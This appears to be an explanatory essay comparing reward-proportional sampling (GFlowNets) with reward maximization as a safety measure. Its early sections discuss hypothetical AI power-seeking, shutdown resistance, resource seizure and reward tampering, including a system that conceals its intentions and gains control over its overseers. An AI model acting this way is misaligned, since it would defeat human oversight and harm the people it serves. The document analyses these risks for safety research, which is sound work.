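# Is sampling in proportion to reward safer than maximizing reward?

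## The two rules and the worry about power

Many AI systems choose among candidates, such as molecules, sentences, plans or scientific theories, using a reward, which is a number that measures how good each candidate is. Engineers usually train such systems by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that pushes the average reward up. Reward-proportional sampling instead produces each candidate with a probability proportional to its reward, so a candidate with twice the reward turns up twice as often. In 2021, researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, built neural networks that sample this way to propose drug-like molecules. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of those researchers, has since included the rule in a plan for safer advanced AI, the Scientist AI, in which a network samples theories that explain data.

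Since at least 2008, writers on AI risk have argued that a capable system built to get the highest possible score would tend to resist shutdown and gather resources, almost regardless of what the score measured. If this danger comes from maximizing, a system that only samples in proportion to reward might avoid it.

### Two ways to choose

A policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. When the actions build something step by step, as when a program adds atoms to a molecule, the policy also determines the probability π(x) of ending up with each finished candidate x. Each finished candidate has a non-negative reward R(x). The policy's expected reward is the average of R(x) weighted by π(x), which is the sum of π(x)R(x) over all candidates.

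Reward maximization means choosing the policy with the highest expected reward. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top scorer, or splits it in any way among candidates that tie for the top. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, start from this fact about reinforcement learning and aim for something else:

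π(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all candidates.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The right-hand side is the target distribution. A network that learns to build objects with these probabilities is called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet.

Three candidates are enough to show the difference. The numbers here, and in the other small calculations below, are illustrations and not published results.

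| Candidate | Reward | Maximizer picks it | Sampler picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | never | 25% of the time |
| B | 1 | never | 25% of the time |
| C | 2 | always | 50% of the time |

The maximizer's expected reward is 2 and the sampler's is 1.5. Choosing uniformly at random would give 1.33, so the sampler's expected reward is closer to that than to the maximizer's.

The sampler also responds to changes in the rewards that don't affect a maximizer's choice. If we add 10 to every reward, the maximizer still picks C every time, but the sampler's preference for C almost disappears, with C's share falling to 12 out of 34, or 35%. If we instead raise every reward to the tenth power, C's share rises to 1,024 out of 1,026. That power is the reward exponent, β, in a sampler with target R(x)^β, and Bengio, Jain and their co-authors present it as a way to control how selective the generator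 is. When β is high enough, the sampler is in practice a maximizer. Knowing that a system samples in proportion to reward therefore tells us little about how cautious it is until we also know how its designers scaled the reward.

Mild optimization is any decision rule that deliberately does not simply pick the best-scoring option. In an entry on the forum LessWrong, plex and TurnTrout (2020) describe it as a way to reduce the damage from optimizing a flawed score. Sampling in proportion to reward is one such rule. Another is the quantilizer, which draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted starting distribution.

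### Why a maximizer might seek power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. The standard example comes from a conference talk of the same year, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), which describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own measure. The chess goal therefore gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programs in a wish to survive. More computers and more energy would also help it play, and nothing in the goal counts against taking them from somebody else.

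*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the observation into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and having more resources. An AI whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi would have reason to acquire matter without limit and to remove whatever threatens it. Later writers group most of Bostrom's list under the term power-seeking, which means acting to keep many future outcomes within reach.

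The important step for a sampler in Bostrom's statement is the "therefore". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis there into two claims: Goal Realization, that power would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit, that many agents will seek it. Goal Realization doesn't depend on how a system chooses, since extra electricity is as useful to a sampler as to a maximizer. Getting from there to Goal Pursuit requires an account of how usefulness leads to behavior, and the formal versions of the argument supply it by assuming a maximizer. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's (2016) *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, the agent takes the feasible strategy with the highest utility. Extra resources never remove a strategy from the feasible set, so the best strategy with them is at least as good as the best one without, and the agent takes them unless its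 utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption.

These proofs assume that the agent maximizes reward, so they don't apply to an agent that samples in proportion to reward. That doesn't prove that sampling removes the danger.

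In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent told to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but a maximizer of expected utility continues as long as the next check adds anything at all and no other action scores higher, so a small goal does not keep its behavior small. To take invented numbers, say a plan that counts the clips once succeeds with probability 0.99, and a plan that seizes a data center to recount them indefinitely succeeds with probability 0.9999. The maximizer always seizes the data center. A sampler that has only these two plans as candidates, and the probability of success as its reward, seizes it 50.2% of the time. The small difference in success probability no longer decides the choice, which is what proponents of sampling hope for. But nothing in the sampling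 rule prevents the seizure either, and most people would not consider a roughly even chance of it safe.

Omohundro thought that almost every sufficiently powerful system would end up as a maximizer, which implies that a capable sampler would probably not stay a sampler. An agent that inconsistently prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, and others can exploit it. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economics. Bostrom is less sure, since an agent that never expects to meet an exploiter loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and Tarsney is skeptical of all arguments of this kind. The argument also has a gap when applied to the sampler in the table, which forgoes half a point of expected reward per draw. Only a system that already treats missing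 reward as a loss has a motive to change that, and a network whose training rewarded it for matching the target seems to have no such motive.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous maximizers themselves are. Thorstad points out that money serves most people's goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were guaranteed to get away with it, because they care about other things too. To support predictions of catastrophe, proponents of the thesis would have to show that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no argument that shows this. Tarsney defends a more modest version, in which power is useful for most goals but one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer when near-absolute power is available, and those are the cases people worry about most.

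### Gaining power and gaming the score

The chess robot resists shutdown even if its goal is exactly what its owner intended. Omohundro separately considered a failure in which the robot's goal is to maximize the number of wins stored in a memory register. The robot can then increase that number directly, without playing chess. Omohundro proposed defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This fixes the register problem but doesn't make the robot less resistant to shutdown.

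The register is a case of proxy exploitation, which means getting a high score through an error in the score. Proxy exploitation need not involve any power. Thorstad retells the story of a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward was the red brick's height, and it learned to stand the red brick on end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, connects such cases with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Optimizing the measure improves the real objective for a while, but past some point it makes the real objective worse.

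Sampling gives some protection against this failure, but less as the error in the reward grows. If C in the table is actually worthless and its reward of 2 is a mistake, the maximizer always picks C and gets nothing of value. The sampler draws C half the time and averages a true value of 0.5. But if the mistake had given C a reward of 1,000, the sampler would draw it 99.8% of the time.

Gaming the score can also lead to seeking power. Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors describe a system that learns that its rewards are numbers in a computer's memory. If it can write to that memory, it can give itself the maximum reward at every step from then on, which is called reward tampering. This works only while nobody switches the system off, so it has a reason to hide its intentions and gain control over the people who could. The argument depends on the system maximizing the total of its future rewards.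 A GFlowNet in its basic form scores one finished object and stops, so it has no future rewards to protect.

### When the candidates are theories

Nothing obliges the reward to measure usefulness. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022), in a tutorial on GFlowNets, let the candidates be theories and set the reward to a product of two numbers. One is the prior, the probability of the theory before anyone looks at the data. The other is the likelihood, the probability that the theory gives to the data that in fact came in. By Bayes' rule,

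P(theory | data) = prior × likelihood / Z,

where Z is again the sum over all candidates. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the theory given the data. A sampler with this reward draws theories from the posterior and does nothing else.

The prior in the Scientist AI proposal shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. Suppose each extra bit halves the prior, and three theories fit the data equally well, with C one bit shorter than A and B. Their posterior probabilities are then 25%, 25% and 50%, as in the earlier table. Drawing C only half the time gave up reward when the candidates were things to produce, but it gives up nothing when they are theories, because the evidence supports only 50% confidence in C. A maximizer, which always reports C, makes a mistake here. If A and B both imply that a drug is toxic and C implies that it is harmless,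 the maximizer puts the risk at zero, while averaging over the posterior puts it at one half.

The reward also depends on the world differently, because it measures how well a theory fits existing data. A theory of the tides fits last year's tide tables equally well whether or not the computer stays on or its owner buys more land. No theory can raise its own score by gaining power, so the instrumental argument doesn't apply to the candidate theories. It could still apply to the network that samples them, if training favored networks for the effects of their answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore require consequence invariance, which means that no training update may depend on what the system's outputs do in the world.

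### Theories, plans and outcomes

A distribution can range over theories, over plans or actions, or over outcomes. People easily confuse these, but a wide spread over one can coexist with near-certainty about another.

A theory only describes the world, so a system can sample a theory in which a company corners the wheat market without affecting the actual market. Bengio, Richardson and their co-authors base their case on this difference between predicting what agents do and being an agent that chooses its outputs to bring something about. The separation is incomplete, because theories can still affect the world through people who read them and then act.

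If a program carries out whatever plan the sampler draws, drawing a plan amounts to acting on it. The 2025 proposal itself includes a warning that sampling probable plans might mimic reward maximization.

Tarsney's framework distinguishes actions from the outcomes they lead to. A strategy may be a set of probabilities over actions, and each strategy produces a "lottery", a set of probabilities over final outcomes. Random actions can still lead to a predictable outcome. Suppose ten routes lead to a town and nine of them cross the same bridge. A traveler who picks a route at random takes each one 10% of the time but crosses the bridge 90% of the time. Similarly, if nearly all the plans for a long project involve keeping the machine switched on, picking a plan at random will almost always keep it on, however varied the plans are. A fixed policy can also have uncertain outcomes, as it does for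 a gambler who always bets on red.

Seven cases follow. A molecule generator tests whether sampling in proportion to reward delivers variety, and how the sampler behaves when the reward is only a proxy for laboratory results. The same sampler, rewritten as a maximizer of a different reward, tests how much the two rules differ. A choice between shutdown and survival tests whether the power-seeking theorems require a maximizer. The quantilizer adds a trusted starting distribution and a bound on harm, and a language model held close to its starting distribution tests whether that kind of closeness is enough when the reward is wrong. The Scientist AI's theory generator samples explanations of data, which is where sampling looks safest. The last case uses the same kind of system to generate plans that are likely to succeed.

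## A molecule generator trained to sample in proportion to reward

In 2021, Bengio and colleagues built the first GFlowNet, which proposes drug-like molecules. It has no way to resist shutdown or acquire anything, so it is not a test of power-seeking. But it was trained only to propose each molecule x with probability R(x)/Z, and researchers have since spent five years measuring how closely such networks match that formula. Any safety argument that starts from "the system samples in proportion to reward" depends on how close the match is.

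### States, actions and flows

The generator starts with nothing and adds one chemical building block at a time. Each partly built molecule is a state. An action either attaches a block to a chosen atom or stops the construction. The finished molecule is a terminal object, and only terminal objects have a reward. No action removes a block, so a construction can't return to an earlier state. There are up to 10^16 states, each with 100 to 2,000 available actions.

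This is difficult because the network has to choose the first block long before there is a finished molecule to score. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) picture a solution as a stream of particles. Each particle leaves the empty starting state, follows one sequence of actions and stops at a finished object. The flow F(s→s') is the number of particles that take the step from s to s', and F(s) is the number that pass through s. Particles never appear or vanish on the way, so as many leave each intermediate state as enter it, a property called flow conservation. If the number that stop at each object x equals its reward R(x), the total flow out of the starting state must be Z, the sum of all rewards.

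Two policies follow from the flows:

P_F(s' | s) = F(s→s') / F(s)

P_B(s | s') = F(s→s') / F(s')

The forward policy P_F gives the share of the particles at s that go on to s'. The backward policy P_B gives the share of the particles at s' that came from s. A generator that starts from nothing and builds a molecule by following P_F finishes at x with probability R(x)/Z.

Suppose the candidates A, B and C from the earlier table, with rewards 1, 1 and 2, are built in two steps. The start leads to state a or state b, a can only become A, and b can become either B or C. The flow through a is 1 and the flow through b is 1 + 2 = 3. The policy therefore goes to b with probability 3/4, and from b to C with probability 2/3. It ends at C with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which matches C's share of the total reward, 2 out of 4.

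In a tree like this one, the flow through a state is the sum of the rewards of every object that can still be reached from it. At each step, the sampler chooses a branch with probability proportional to that sum, regardless of the branch's best or average reward. If one branch holds a single object with reward 10 and another holds a hundred objects with reward 1, the maximizer always takes the first branch and the sampler takes the second 91% of the time. The sampler's choices therefore depend less than a maximizer's on which object is best, but they favor branches that keep more total reward within reach. That looks like power-seeking, which becomes a concern when one of the branches leads to the sampler being switched off.

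The same molecule can be built from its blocks in many different orders. Suppose C can be reached from a as well as from b. A generator that adds up reachable reward counts C twice. It assigns 3 to each side and ends at C two thirds of the time instead of half. Bengio and colleagues proved that, in general, such a generator samples each object in proportion to its reward times the number of routes to it. Large molecules have far more routes than small ones, so this generator would produce them exponentially too often. A flow avoids the double counting by dividing C's reward among its routes. If one unit arrives from a and one from b, each of those two states carries a flow of 2, and the generator ends at C half the time. The split needn't be even, because any backward policy gives a valid flow. The target therefore determines how often each object appears, but not how the generator reaches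 it.

### Two training conditions

Nobody can write down the flows for 10^16 states, so a neural network estimates them. The 2021 version uses the flow-matching condition, which has to hold at every state s' except the start:

sum of F(s→s') over all s leading to s' = R(s') + sum of F(s'→s'') over all s'' that follow

Here R(s') is zero for unfinished states. At each state the network passes through while building a molecule, the training program compares the logarithm of the flow in with the logarithm of the flow out. The squared difference is the loss, which training reduces. Logarithms are necessary because flows near the start are exponentially larger than flows near the end and would otherwise dominate the loss.

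Corrections of this kind pass information along a construction one step at a time, which is slow when constructions are long. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced them with a single condition on a complete construction, from the start s₀ to a finished object sₙ = x:

Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀ | s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ)

The network learns Z along with the two policies, and the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. In a tree, every state has one predecessor, so all the backward probabilities are 1. For C in the small tree, the left side is 4 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2, which equals C's reward. For a partly trained network that goes to b only half the time, the left side is 4 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 4/3. The loss on that construction is about 0.16, and the next update makes the route to C more likely.

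Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero on every complete construction, the forward policy samples exactly in proportion to reward. The training constructions can come from any source, such as an older version of the network or random choices, as long as they cover every possible construction.

The trajectory-balance loss penalizes a GFlowNet equally for making an object twice as often as the target requires and for making it half as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't penalize overproduction in this way, because making the best object more often always increases the expected reward. But GFlowNet training can also be rewritten as maximizing a different reward, which is the next case.

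### The experiment of 2021

Bengio and colleagues first tested the method on a four-dimensional grid with eight positions along each side. The grid has only 4,096 cells, so they could compute the target distribution exactly. It has 16 separate regions of high reward, called modes. The GFlowNet matched the target closely and found all 16 modes faster than the competing methods did.

The reward was a prediction of how strongly a molecule binds to the protein soluble epoxide hydrolase. The prediction came from a second neural network, trained on 300,000 molecules that a docking program had scored by simulating how they fit the protein. Most scores fell between 0 and 10, and only 233 molecules in the dataset scored above 8. The GFlowNet generated up to a million molecules during training, taking 5% of its actions at random to explore.

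Its two main competitors were PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and MARS, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. MARS changes a molecule a little at a time and, given long enough, also samples in proportion to reward.

In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules that scored above 8, only 39 of which were in the original dataset. The researchers also counted modes, treating molecules with the same central skeleton as one mode. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 modes with scores above 8, compared with fewer than 100 for MARS. Its thousand best molecules were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.44 (1 means identical), compared with 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO. PPO's scores stopped improving after a while, which the researchers had expected because reinforcement learning tends to converge on solutions that are good enough.

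This was a strong result for 2021, and it shows that the sampler produced a variety of molecules, but not that it produced them in the right proportions. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) compared popular measures with the true error on problems small enough to compute it. They found that neither the number of high-reward objects nor the average reward of the best ones reliably tracks how close a sampler is to its target. Another common measure, called accuracy, divides the average reward of the samples by the average that a perfect sampler would get, and caps the result at 1. A pure maximizer's average reward is always at least as high as a perfect sampler's, so it scores 1 without sampling in proportion to reward.

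The high scores also came from a proxy. A drug developer wants a molecule that blocks the protein safely in a human body, and nobody can put that into a formula. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that a molecule chosen only for its predicted binding may also bind to many other proteins and be toxic. They recommend sampling as a hedge. If one family of molecules scores high because of an error in the proxy, a varied batch still contains other families.

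Another experiment in the 2021 paper shows how the hedge works. The researchers began with a proxy trained on just 2,000 docked molecules. In each round, they had the generator propose 200 new molecules, ran the docking program on them and retrained the proxy with the results. The GFlowNet consistently found better molecules than MARS or random selection did. PPO's training was so unstable that the researchers reported no numbers for it.

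In that loop, a bad molecule uses up one docking run, and the next round corrects the proxy. The variety helps because something more reliable than the proxy checks each batch before anyone relies on it. A system that draws a single plan and carries it out samples with the same probabilities, but nothing checks the plan first.

### The reward exponent

Sampling in direct proportion to reward is barely selective in a large space, because mediocre candidates heavily outnumber good ones. Suppose a million molecules score 4 and a thousand score 8. Each of the better molecules is twice as likely to be drawn as each of the others, but together they make up only 0.2% of the draws. Similarly, on a ten-dimensional test grid that researchers used in 2026, a sampler that drew exactly in proportion to reward would land on one of the 1,024 best cells less than once in a hundred tries.

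Users therefore set the reward exponent β above 1. In the invented example, the share of good molecules changes like this:

| Reward exponent β | Share of draws that score 8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

With only the three candidates A, B and C, the change comes sooner, and the sampler draws C 99.2% of the time at β = 8.

Bengio and colleagues used an exponent of β = 4 for molecules, which shifted the scores of the generated molecules upward, as intended. Later work often builds the exponent into the reward. One task in *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) is to produce strings of zeros and ones that resemble a hidden set of targets, and the reward formula amounts to an exponent of 20. A 32-bit string that matches a target is then about 500 times as likely as one that is ten edits away from the nearest target, compared with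 1.4 times as likely with an exponent of 1. Exponents from different projects aren't comparable, because a power of 4 widens the differences between rewards much more when the reward already varies a millionfold than when it is a score between 0 and 10.

The exponent also amplifies errors in the reward. If the proxy overrates a molecule by 20%, a sampler with β = 1 draws it 1.2 times as often as it should, relative to the others. At β = 4 the factor is about 2, and at β = 20 it is about 38. Sampling was attractive because it tolerates errors in the reward, but that tolerance shrinks as users raise β to make the sampler more useful. A developer with a commercial interest in good candidates has a reason to raise β, and the training method doesn't limit how high it can go.

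### How far trained samplers miss their target

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says GFlowNets avoid mode collapse "by construction". Mode collapse is when a generator concentrates on a few high-reward regions and neglects the rest. The claim is true of the target distribution, but not always of the trained network.

The small tree shows how a network can reach zero training loss without sampling in proportion to reward. Suppose training never visits state b. The network can then learn a value of 1 for Z and go to a every time. The balance condition for A holds exactly, since 1 × 1 = 1, so the loss is zero on every construction the network makes. But the network always produces A, when it should produce A a quarter of the time.

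Real networks start out giving every action some probability, so they could in principle reach everything, but the probability of reaching a distant region can be so small that training never gets there. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple case, a chain of 100 states in which the generator can only advance or stop. The reward is 101 for stopping at either end and 1 for stopping anywhere else, so a correct sampler stops at the far end about a third of the time. With ordinary training, the network discovered the far end only after about 190,000 attempts, because it had learned to stop at the near end. Adding some random actions, the usual remedy, wasn't enough.

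Malek and colleagues found larger errors when the task was to write correctly balanced strings of parentheses. For strings of 40 and 48 characters, ordinary training got the total probability of valid strings wrong by 0.99, where 1 is the largest possible error. Among 16,000 samples of length 40, only about 89 were distinct valid strings. At length 24, the error from the same training was only 0.01. They then added a second network that searches for constructions where the first has a high loss, which cut the error to 0.02 at length 40 and 0.05 at length 48.

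Dall'Antonia and colleagues studied where a GFlowNet misplaces probability, using a target with two rings of high reward, one farther from the starting point. The ordinary GFlowNet put most of its probability on a single region that it already modeled well and kept sampling there, neglecting the more distant ring. The researchers call a region over-allocated when the sampler's implied reward for it is at least some chosen multiple of the true reward. To correct this, they train a second network to explore only outside such regions.

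*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, 2026) reports that trained GFlowNets often miss modes, and that the balance conditions can fail badly in undiscovered regions even when the measured loss is low. More computing power doesn't solve this if every attempt comes from the same network, because the network keeps returning to regions it has already found. The researchers instead divide the space among up to 64 networks. On a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 optimal genotypes, their best method found 39% of them, compared with 31% for 64 independent networks and 20% for 64 networks trained as one.

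That problem has 20 positions on the genome with two settings each, or about a million possible genotypes. The networks made 262 million attempts in total, enough to build every genotype 250 times. The result is less serious than it sounds because the 1,024 optima don't all have the same reward. Even a perfect sampler would draw some of them rarely, so missing 61% of the optima doesn't mean missing 61% of the probability. And on a test grid where Younis and colleagues could compare the combined sampler with the exact target, four networks together matched the target almost perfectly across all 1,024 modes.

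Language models trained as GFlowNets have the same trouble. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports mode collapse in these models and attributes it partly to repeated training on stored examples, which cover a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Larger state spaces also make it harder for GFlowNets to generalize, according to *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025), which may be a problem for using them to sample plans or theories about the whole world.

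Some errors have nothing to do with exploration. Da Silva and colleagues proved that for some simple targets, no GFlowNet built on standard graph neural networks can sample correctly, because such networks cannot distinguish certain partly built graphs. They also showed that an error of the same size can do more damage near the start of a construction than near the end. In the small tree, one extra unit of flow into state a raises A's probability from 25% to 40%.

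### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the sampler's probabilities and the target's. It is also the largest difference between the two probabilities of any single event. In the tree whose sampler never visits b, it is 0.75. Some papers report the L1 distance, which is twice as large.

Computing it requires the probability of every object, which is feasible for a small grid but not for molecules. Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) interviewed GFlowNet developers at Mila for *GFlowState* and report that people instead take a reference set of objects, estimate how likely the sampler is to produce each one, and check whether the log-probabilities correlate with the log-rewards.

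This check measures only correlation, so it can't distinguish a mild sampler from a near-maximizer, a difference that matters for safety. A sampler that draws in proportion to R(x)^8 has log-probabilities exactly eight times as steep as they should be, but they still lie on a straight line, so the correlation is a perfect 1. One would have to look at the slope to tell the two apart. The reference set also contains only objects that somebody already knew about. da Silva and colleagues propose a better test, which compares the sampler with the target inside many randomly chosen subsets of objects. On problems where they could compute the true error, the test tracked it closely and needed up to a thousand times less computing.

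There is also a theoretical guarantee, with a condition attached. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the gap between sampler and target as follows:

gap ≤ c × √(2 × coverage ratio × loss)

The gap here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, summed over both directions. For trajectory balance, c is at most 2. The coverage ratio is large when the sampler and the target disagree about constructions that training seldom visits. If training visits everything reasonably often, cutting the loss to a hundredth cuts the bound to a tenth. But if the two disagree about a construction that training never visits, the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the gap, so a low loss is good evidence only about the constructions that training has visited.

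### Safety claims that assume an exact match

Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because dangerous plans make up only a millionth of the total reward, so a proportional sampler would draw one about once in a million tries. Suppose the trained network is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of its target. That accuracy would be excellent for a chemist but nearly useless for the safety argument, because the network could still draw a dangerous plan 1% of the time, ten thousand times as often as the developer claims.

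A sampler that misses its target does not turn into a maximizer, which would at least be predictable. The collapsed network in the tree always produces A, which has half the reward of C. The errors in these studies depend on which candidates were explored during training, and none of the experiments tested whether the errors tend to be harmful. But missing a mode can be harmful when the candidates are theories. A sampler that never finds the theories on which a drug is toxic will assign all its probability to the drug being harmless, with a low loss.

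To repair the argument, the developer would need a bound on the error for the dangerous candidates specifically, which is hard to get from training statistics. If those candidates have low rewards, a sampler that works as intended almost never produces them, so the loss contains almost no information about them unless someone deliberately adds them to the training examples.

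## The same sampler written as a reward maximizer

A proportional sampler is also a maximizer, even though it picks C only half the time and a reward maximizer always picks it. The sampler scores higher than any other policy on a quantity closely related to expected reward, and researchers can train GFlowNets by running standard reinforcement learning on that quantity. Because the same system can be described either way, a safety argument needs more than the claim that it samples instead of maximizing.

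### Log reward plus entropy

The argument needs two definitions. The entropy of a policy measures how spread out its choices are:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) ln π(x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all finished candidates. Entropy is zero for a policy that always makes the same object, and ln n for a policy that picks evenly among n objects. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π is from a target p:

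KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x) / p(x))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Now score each policy by its expected log reward plus its entropy. The two sums combine into one:

Σ π(x) ln R(x) + H(π) = Σ π(x) ln(R(x) / π(x))

The target distribution is p(x) = R(x)/Z, so R(x) equals Z × p(x). Substituting this, and using the fact that the probabilities π(x) add up to one, gives

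score = ln Z − KL(π‖p)

The policy does not affect ln Z, so the score can be raised only by reducing the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals p, so the proportional sampler is the unique policy with the highest score.

For the three candidates with rewards 1, 1 and 2, Z is 4 and the highest possible score is ln 4:

| Policy | Expected log reward | Entropy | Score |
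|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Uniform | 0.231 | 1.099 | 1.330 |
| Proportional to reward | 0.347 | 1.040 | 1.386 |

Always choosing the best object gets only half the maximum. The uniform policy, which ignores the rewards altogether, comes within 0.06 of it.

Designers can also give the entropy a weight λ other than 1. The best policy then samples in proportion to R(x)^(1/λ), so the reward exponent β from the last section is 1/λ. The sampler with β = 8, which draws C 99.2% of the time, maximizes log reward plus one eighth of the entropy. At λ = 0 the entropy term disappears, so lowering λ from 1 to 0 turns sampling in proportion to reward into ordinary reward maximization.

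### Objects with several routes

This derivation treats the choice of an object as a single draw, but a GFlowNet makes many small choices. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, a standard method, adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step. The result is the same as for a single draw if the choices form a tree, because each object then has only one route. But when a molecule can be built by many routes, the bonus also rewards variety in the order of construction.

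When both a and b lead to C in the small example, the best policy under the plain entropy bonus has the same fault as the generator that counted C twice. It makes C two thirds of the time and scores ln 6, or 1.79, because the rewards at the ends of the four routes add up to 6. A correct sampler, which makes C half the time, scores at most 1.73. More training would not help, because this policy already maximizes the wrong objective. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues treated this bias as a strong reason to use GFlowNets instead, and concluded that the two methods agree only on trees.

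Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, refuted that conclusion by changing the reward. For each step from s to s', they add ln P_B(s | s'), the logarithm of the backward policy. The backward policy divides the credit for a state among the states that lead to it. If it splits C evenly between a and b, each step into C adds ln ½, or −0.69, to the reward. The correct sampler takes such a step half the time, so its score drops from 1.73 to 1.39, which is ln 4 again. The policy that overproduces C takes one two thirds of the time, so its score drops from 1.79 to 1.33. The backward probabilities of an object's routes always add up to one, so together the routes count as a single route.

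The best policy is the GFlowNet's forward policy at every state if the sampler gets these step rewards and ln R(x) at the end, later rewards aren't discounted, and the entropy weight is exactly 1. The score is again ln Z minus a KL divergence, now between distributions over whole constructions. The divergence between the resulting distributions over objects can't be larger, so a policy that scores close to the maximum also nearly matches the target distribution.

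Changing the weight without rescaling the backward term brings the bias back. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) prove the general version, in which the correction is λ ln P_B and the target can have any exponent. They trace the original mismatch to the plain entropy bonus, which fixes a distribution over the ways of building objects, whereas a GFlowNet fixes one over the finished objects.

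### Training the sampler as a maximizer

The connection to the maximizer extends to how GFlowNets are trained. Deleu and colleagues show that the trajectory-balance loss is equivalent to the loss of Path Consistency Learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, once the reward includes the correction. Tiapkin and colleagues add that when a network learns from its own constructions, the trajectory-balance loss pushes its policy, on average, in the same direction as directly maximizing the corrected score.

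Standard reinforcement learning algorithms also work well in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues trained samplers with Munchausen DQN, which was not designed for this purpose. On small grids, it converged faster than the GFlowNet losses when every method used the same fixed backward policy. On the molecule task from 2021, it found more modes than any of those losses.

PPO, which did badly in the 2021 experiment, needed more changes. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, point out that Bengio and colleagues had run it without the backward-policy rewards and without the full entropy term. With only a reward at the end and no entropy term, the best policy is to make the top-scoring molecule every time. The low diversity of PPO's molecules in 2021 is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because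 PPO wasn't being trained to sample in proportion to reward.

Their corrected version, Ent-PPO, restores both terms. It also adjusts for PPO's reuse of each batch of constructions over several updates. Those updates change the policy's entropy, so an entropy bonus computed at the start goes out of date. On three small benchmarks, Ent-PPO matched or beat the standard GFlowNet losses in distance from the target, and on the 2021 molecule task it covered the target better than they did. When the researchers removed the adjustment and reused each batch 16 or 32 times, training stalled farther from the target.

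The same sampler can also be built without maximizing anything. In *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks*, He, Bengio and colleagues (2025) start with a walker that picks every action at random. They multiply each object's reward by the number of actions available at each step on the way to it, then compute the average scaled reward the walker gets from each state. In the original small tree, the scaled rewards of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 8, and the averages are 2 at state a and 6 at state b. A generator that chooses branches in proportion to these numbers goes to b three quarters of the time and from there to C two thirds of the time. It therefore makes C half the time, which matches C's share of the total reward. The method works on every tree and on some other graphs.

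### What the equivalence does and doesn't imply

Balancing flows, maximizing log reward plus entropy, and evaluating a random walker can all produce exactly the same probabilities. A system that behaves identically under all three descriptions is equally safe under each. If proportional sampling is safer than reward maximization, the reason must be the probabilities themselves or what the system's outputs can affect.

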